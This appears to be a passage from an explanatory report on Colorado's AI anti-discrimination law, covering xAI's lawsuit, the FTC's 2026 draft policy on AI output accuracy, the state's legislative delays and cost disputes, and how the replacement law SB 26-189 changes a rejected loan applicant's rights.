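- Due process. Terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" are too vague, in xAI's view, and leave the attorney general free to decide what they mean.
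- Equal protection. xAI says that the act condemns some discrimination while approving discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The equal protection argument depends on a shortened quotation that leaves out a limit on the exclusion, which covers only efforts to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants. Under the exclusion, an employer could use AI to advertise a job more widely, but not to choose among the applicants by race. The act did not require anyone to use the exclusion, and other civil rights laws still applied to those who did.

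The commerce argument also has problems. xAI has no offices in Colorado, but it says in the same complaint that it does business and has many registered users there. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farms elsewhere, and rejected the idea that state laws that control conduct outside the state are nearly always invalid. The vagueness claim looks stronger, since even sympathetic readers disagreed about what the act's definitions covered. The courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output, let alone a score that an employer uses to reject someone.

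xAI also quoted doubts about the law from Polis and Weiser themselves. Both men wanted to change it, but wanting to amend a law is different from conceding that it is unconstitutional.

The United States asked to join the case on xAI's side on April 24. The Justice Department objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the government join the same day, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles it to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. He did not rule on the government's argument.

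Colorado has said little publicly in response to these allegations. Mekelburg (2026) reported in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* that the attorney general's office declined to comment. Weiser did not oppose the Justice Department's entry into the suit and agreed to a pause before his formal reply was due.

### The July 2026 proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took up the argument next. In his order, Trump had told the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI's "truthful outputs". Its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft, which appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, 2026.

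The argument is that customers expect an AI system to give them accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward some other aim deceives them, even if it does so to obey a state law. On this reasoning, such a law conflicts with the federal ban on deception, and federal law prevails. The FTC said in its announcement that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies" into altering output for ideological ends.

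By then Colorado had repealed the duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination, as Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out. The FTC knew the law had changed, because its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to Colorado's "recently revised" act. But the commission's objection fits the old law better than the new one, which Arnold & Porter describe as a lighter framework focused on disclosure.

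The draft also weakens the claim that companies can't obey both a state law and the federal one. The FTC accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims. If so, the company could obey both laws by telling customers what it was doing. SB 24-205 itself would have required companies to publish how they managed the risk of discrimination.

Critics attacked both the premise and the legal theory. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive. The digital rights group EFF (2026) said that the commission could not override state laws that Congress had left in place, and that it would violate the First Amendment by judging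 which AI answers were accurate enough. xAI's complaint about Colorado is similar to that last objection, but is directed at the state rather than the federal government. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline that the statement's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

### Where the case stands

No court has decided whether SB 24-205 was constitutional. On April 27, 2026, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a pause that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado had all requested. This gave the government the result it wanted for the time being, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives practical reasons, such as sparing the parties the cost of litigation, and does not discuss the constitutional claims. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free markets, nevertheless wrote that the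 Justice Department's task force had "won its first legal challenge".

The order pausing enforcement bars Weiser from investigating or prosecuting violations of SB 24-205, or of any replacement passed in the same legislative session, that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for an injunction. It is not limited to violations by xAI, and it covers SB 26-189, which replaced the act. If SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, before the court has ruled, companies will have duties under it that the attorney general cannot yet enforce.

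xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the new law, and may amend its complaint to match. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on proposed rules for October 26, according to Mills. As of November 16, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no request for an injunction and no answer from Colorado. The latest entry, from October 2, concerned a lawyer's withdrawal from the case.

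## Why did Colorado officials delay the law and then replace it?

Within a month of Polis signing SB 24-205, Colorado's leaders promised to revise it, but they disagreed for almost two years about how. They postponed the law once, in August 2025, and replaced it in May 2026.

### A signature "with reservations"

Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, but wrote in an accompanying letter that he did so "with reservations". He warned of a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). He also objected to a patchwork of state AI laws, more than a year before Cruz attacked the act. He wrote that protecting consumers from AI discrimination was "better considered and applied by the federal government", as the Reason Foundation quotes him. If Congress did nothing, he wanted the legislature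 to amend the act before it took effect. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he had told reporters that month that the 2026 start left "ample time" for improvements.

Rodriguez and Maroney had planned matching laws in Colorado and Connecticut, but Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened a veto as the Colorado bill neared its final votes. Polis's administration asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force, and he refused. Weiser's office testified at the time that the bill had too few guardrails, which was the opposite of Polis's concern.

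The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that people could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse", since they could not know whether an algorithm had discriminated. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the enforcement provisions were very weak and the small-business exemption was far too broad, but he still called the bill as good as he could have hoped for.

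In June 2024 Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez issued an open letter promising to revise the law and "minimize unintended consequences".

### Two failures in two days

Rodriguez introduced his revision, SB 25-318, on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. It would have narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, exempted more small companies, removed some reporting duties and put off the most demanding ones until 2027.

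The Senate business committee heard the bill on May 5. Weiser (2025) called the 2024 act "problematic" in his written testimony, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, and asked for a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it in time. He objected mainly to the duties on deployers. He argued that because so much ordinary software now contains AI, the act would cover many organizations unprepared for it and create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He suggested requiring deployers only to disclose their use of AI and assigning any impact assessments to developers, with an exemption for startups.

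The technology association opposed the revision too. The head of the state bankers' association said banks would have to notify customers every time they declined a card payment as suspected fraud. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO labor federation, replied that "we gave industry 90% of what they wanted". Rodriguez had planned to offer a delay of about two months, but gave up and asked the committee to kill his bill. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, then proposed a delay to January 2027. His proposal failed 3 to 4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025), and the committee killed the bill.

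That afternoon Polis, Weiser, Denver mayor Mike Johnston, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet and U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, all Democrats, wrote to the legislature asking it to delay the act until January 2027. They wanted time for a framework that protected privacy and fairness "without stifling innovation or driving business away from our state", according to the letter quoted in The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025). Bennet and Weiser were both running to succeed Polis as governor.

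The next night, Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, tried to attach the delay to SB 25-322, a bill about the attorney general's handling of consumer protection claims. The House had to give it preliminary approval by midnight. Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 act, talked until the deadline and the bill died, according to Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025). She said companies had already had plenty of time to prepare. The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) quotes her as saying that if legislators kept giving them more, "they're going to try to repeal the law".

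### The August 2025 special session

Polis called the legislature back on August 21, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million that followed from the federal tax law. He also put the AI act on the agenda.

Two rival bills would have replaced the act. Rodriguez and Titone's SB 25B-004 dropped the risk assessments and instead required a deployer that turned someone down to list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. It also made developers and deployers liable when a deployer's use of a system broke the law, although a developer could escape liability by taking all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. EPIC wrote that the bill came out of talks that public interest and labor groups held with Colorado's schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses.

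HB 25B-1008, from Lindstedt and Representative Michael Carter, another Democrat, would have required much less of companies. They would have had to tell consumers when an AI system was being used to interact with them, and the bill confirmed that existing discrimination law applied to AI. Two Polis administration officials praised the bill, while the technology association called the 20-item list in Rodriguez's bill "technically infeasible", according to The Sum & Substance's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025). Charles Brennan of the Colorado Center on Law and Policy said that HB 25B-1008 "masquerades as a consumer-protection bill".

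On the second day, a House committee cut HB 25B-1008 down to a delay of the law until October 2026. Titone wanted the delay to last only until May. Wilson reported in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law* that she said negotiators who are given too much slack "cut the rope and run away".

Democratic leaders told colleagues on Sunday, August 24 that they had the framework of a deal. It fell apart on Monday, mainly over how much liability developers and deployers should bear for discrimination, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Rodriguez said that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* recounts that he tried to withdraw the liability amendment, but it was too late. He then replaced the text of SB 25B-004 with one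 that only delayed the law from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Titone took her name off the bill in protest, and Polis signed it on August 28.

### What would the act have cost?

Polis's call for the special session referred to the act's "costly implementation". Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session* reported that a state presentation put the cost to state agencies at $2.5 million to $5 million. Titone was astonished, because the legislature's nonpartisan staff had budgeted nothing for the act in 2024. The governor's office replied that agencies now expected extra work, and that budgeting two years ahead would have been unusual.

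The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. In 2024, the staff had thought the act did not clearly apply to any existing state system, because most of those systems followed rules that people had programmed. Software vendors then added generative AI to everyday products, and agencies disagreed about which of their systems the act covered. The Judicial Department thought the act covered software that gives people on probation a risk score. The department asked for seven full-time staff to comply and received funding for half of one full-time position.

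This disagreement is better evidence against the act than the dollar figures are, because it shows that even state agencies could not tell what the law covered.

A larger estimate from that week, about $4.4 million in the first year and $7.1 million a year afterwards, was for Rodriguez's rewrite, not the 2024 act. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected that bill to cover at least 19 state systems and to require the 20-item list for about 71,000 people a year in the probation system alone. In its *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025) for the lighter bill, the staff estimated that repealing the 2024 act would save only about $67,000 a year. That figure counts only money the legislature had already set aside, so it probably understates the act's real cost.

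Evidence on costs outside state government is more limited. Carter, who sat on the Aurora school board, said the district expected to pay $1.5 million to comply. The Reason Foundation cites an estimate of about $20,000 per private company in the first year, but Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made that estimate while studying a similar California law.

The most widely repeated numbers come from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that promotes free enterprise. The day before the special session, it forecast that by 2030 the act could reduce technology-sector employment by up to 30,359 jobs and state GDP by $5.5 billion. It also forecast a loss of about 40,000 jobs among companies that use AI. For that second figure, it assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, including finance, housing and health care,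 and estimated the effect on jobs with REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. Because the 1 percent increase was an assumption, the forecast is not evidence that the act would have raised costs by that much.

In June 2026, after the act had been replaced, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) posted an opinion piece that repeated the first forecast and linked the law to a "tech-exodus". The act's duties never took effect, so any company that left Colorado because of them did so in anticipation.

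### Polis and Weiser on a federal ban

When House Republicans proposed the moratorium in May 2025, Polis backed a pause on state laws to give Congress time to write "smart AI protections for consumers". His plan, unlike Cruz's provision, was for the pause to end in a national consumer protection law.

Weiser criticized the act as sharply as Polis but drew a different conclusion. Late in 2025, he joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in opposing a broad moratorium. He also sent Congress his own letter, which argued that "where states adopt problematic laws, the answer is to improve them." He warned that a long, general ban without a federal framework would lead to "great mischief", including immunity for companies that used AI to cause harm. He argued that any federal framework that replaced state laws should let state attorneys general enforce it.

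By then a draft of Trump's executive order was circulating, and it included a threat to withhold federal money from Colorado because of the act. Weiser repeated that the act had "much room for improvement", but he called the threat unlawful and unconstitutional and said he would go to court if Trump carried it out.

In May, Bennet had joined both men in asking for the delay, but their letter was addressed to Colorado's legislature and concerned only the state's timetable. Titone thought the demands for more time had less to do with the schedule than with officials in Washington, who "don't want any kind of regulation anymore".

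### What SB 26-189 changed

Polis convened a working group on the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's recommendation, and the group released a draft bill in March 2026. Its meetings were not fully public, according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). Rodriguez introduced a nearly identical bill, SB 26-189, at the start of May. The technology association and the ACLU of Colorado testified for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026), while Consumer Reports and several labor groups asked for changes. The legislature passed the bill on May 12 and Polis signed it two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology in consequential decisions* (2026).

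The new law repeals the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Companies no longer have to maintain a risk program, complete impact assessments and annual reviews, publish statements about their systems, or report discrimination to the attorney general. The new law also drops legal services from the decisions it covers and exempts most health care providers and health insurers, except as employers.

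The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly requires disclosure. It applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. Developers must still give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data and limitations. Deployers must still notify people beforehand, explain a refusal, and allow them to correct data and ask for human review. The law excludes fraud prevention, which the bankers had worried the original law would cover.

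The replacement law also addresses the liability dispute that had caused the August deal to fail. If someone sues under existing state discrimination law over an automated decision, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how responsible each was. A developer is not liable for uses it did not intend, advertise or agree to. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

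As under the old law, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The working group had proposed a permanent provision allowing up to 90 days, which Rodriguez called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) estimates that the state will spend $56,286 on the law, a one-time cost for writing the rules.

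The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and Weiser must adopt rules on explanations and human review by then. The proposals scheduled for hearing in October 2026 were part of that process. The rules may specify how a company should describe a system's role in a decision, with examples for particular industries, and how the state's notices fit with those federal law already requires. The court order in the xAI case prevents Weiser from enforcing the law for now, even once the rules are final.

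### The refused loan under the new law

Suppose the woman who was refused a car loan because of her score of 52 applies again in 2027, with the same result. The lender has to tell her beforehand that it uses a scoring model, but a prominent link or posted notice is enough. Within thirty days of refusing her, it must describe the decision and the model's role in it in plain language, and tell her what her rights are.

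Under the old act, the rejected loan applicant would automatically have learned the main reasons, how much the score counted and where the data came from. Now she has to ask before the lender must tell her that her payment history came from the credit bureau. Federal credit law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, but rejected job applicants generally have no such federal right, so the change matters more for hiring.

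She can still demand a correction of the paid-off debt, but not of the score itself. She can also ask for human review, which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The old test was technical feasibility, so a lender may now be able to refuse because of cost. But the new law is stricter about what counts as a review. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must look at the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the model.

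The biggest difference, which she would never see, is that the lender no longer has to check whether its model rejects applicants from one ethnic group so often that it breaks the law. If it does, she could still sue under whatever discrimination law applies, but she would have to find the pattern herself.

The new law has no small-business exemption because it dropped the duties from which the old law exempted small deployers. A lender with 30 employees therefore has the same duties to a loan applicant as one with 200.

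### Unworkable, or outspent?

Rodriguez told the Senate committee on May 5, 2026, that the 2024 act had not survived the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending. He gave no total in the remarks Colorado Newsline quotes, but the record of the negotiations partly supports him. The technology association opposed even the 2025 bill that would have loosened the act, and Rodriguez said the large technology companies broke a deal that other businesses had accepted.

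Still, companies also lobby against laws that really are hard to follow. Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, thought it was unworkable for deployers, and state agencies could not agree on what it covered. In August 2025, Rodriguez himself proposed dropping its risk assessments.

He also blamed the Trump administration, which he said had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". The xAI lawsuit cannot have shaped much of the new law's content, because the working group published its draft in March, before xAI sued in April. Trump's executive order came in December, early enough to have influenced the group.

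The practical objections explain the delay and the lighter duties on deployers better than they explain the rest of the repeal. Weiser had wanted to move impact assessments to developers and thought it reasonable to require "appropriate testing and oversight" of them, but SB 26-189 requires neither. Adam Fox, a consumer advocate in the working group, defended the result as a compromise with "tradeoffs and concessions" on all sides. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, described the second as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements".
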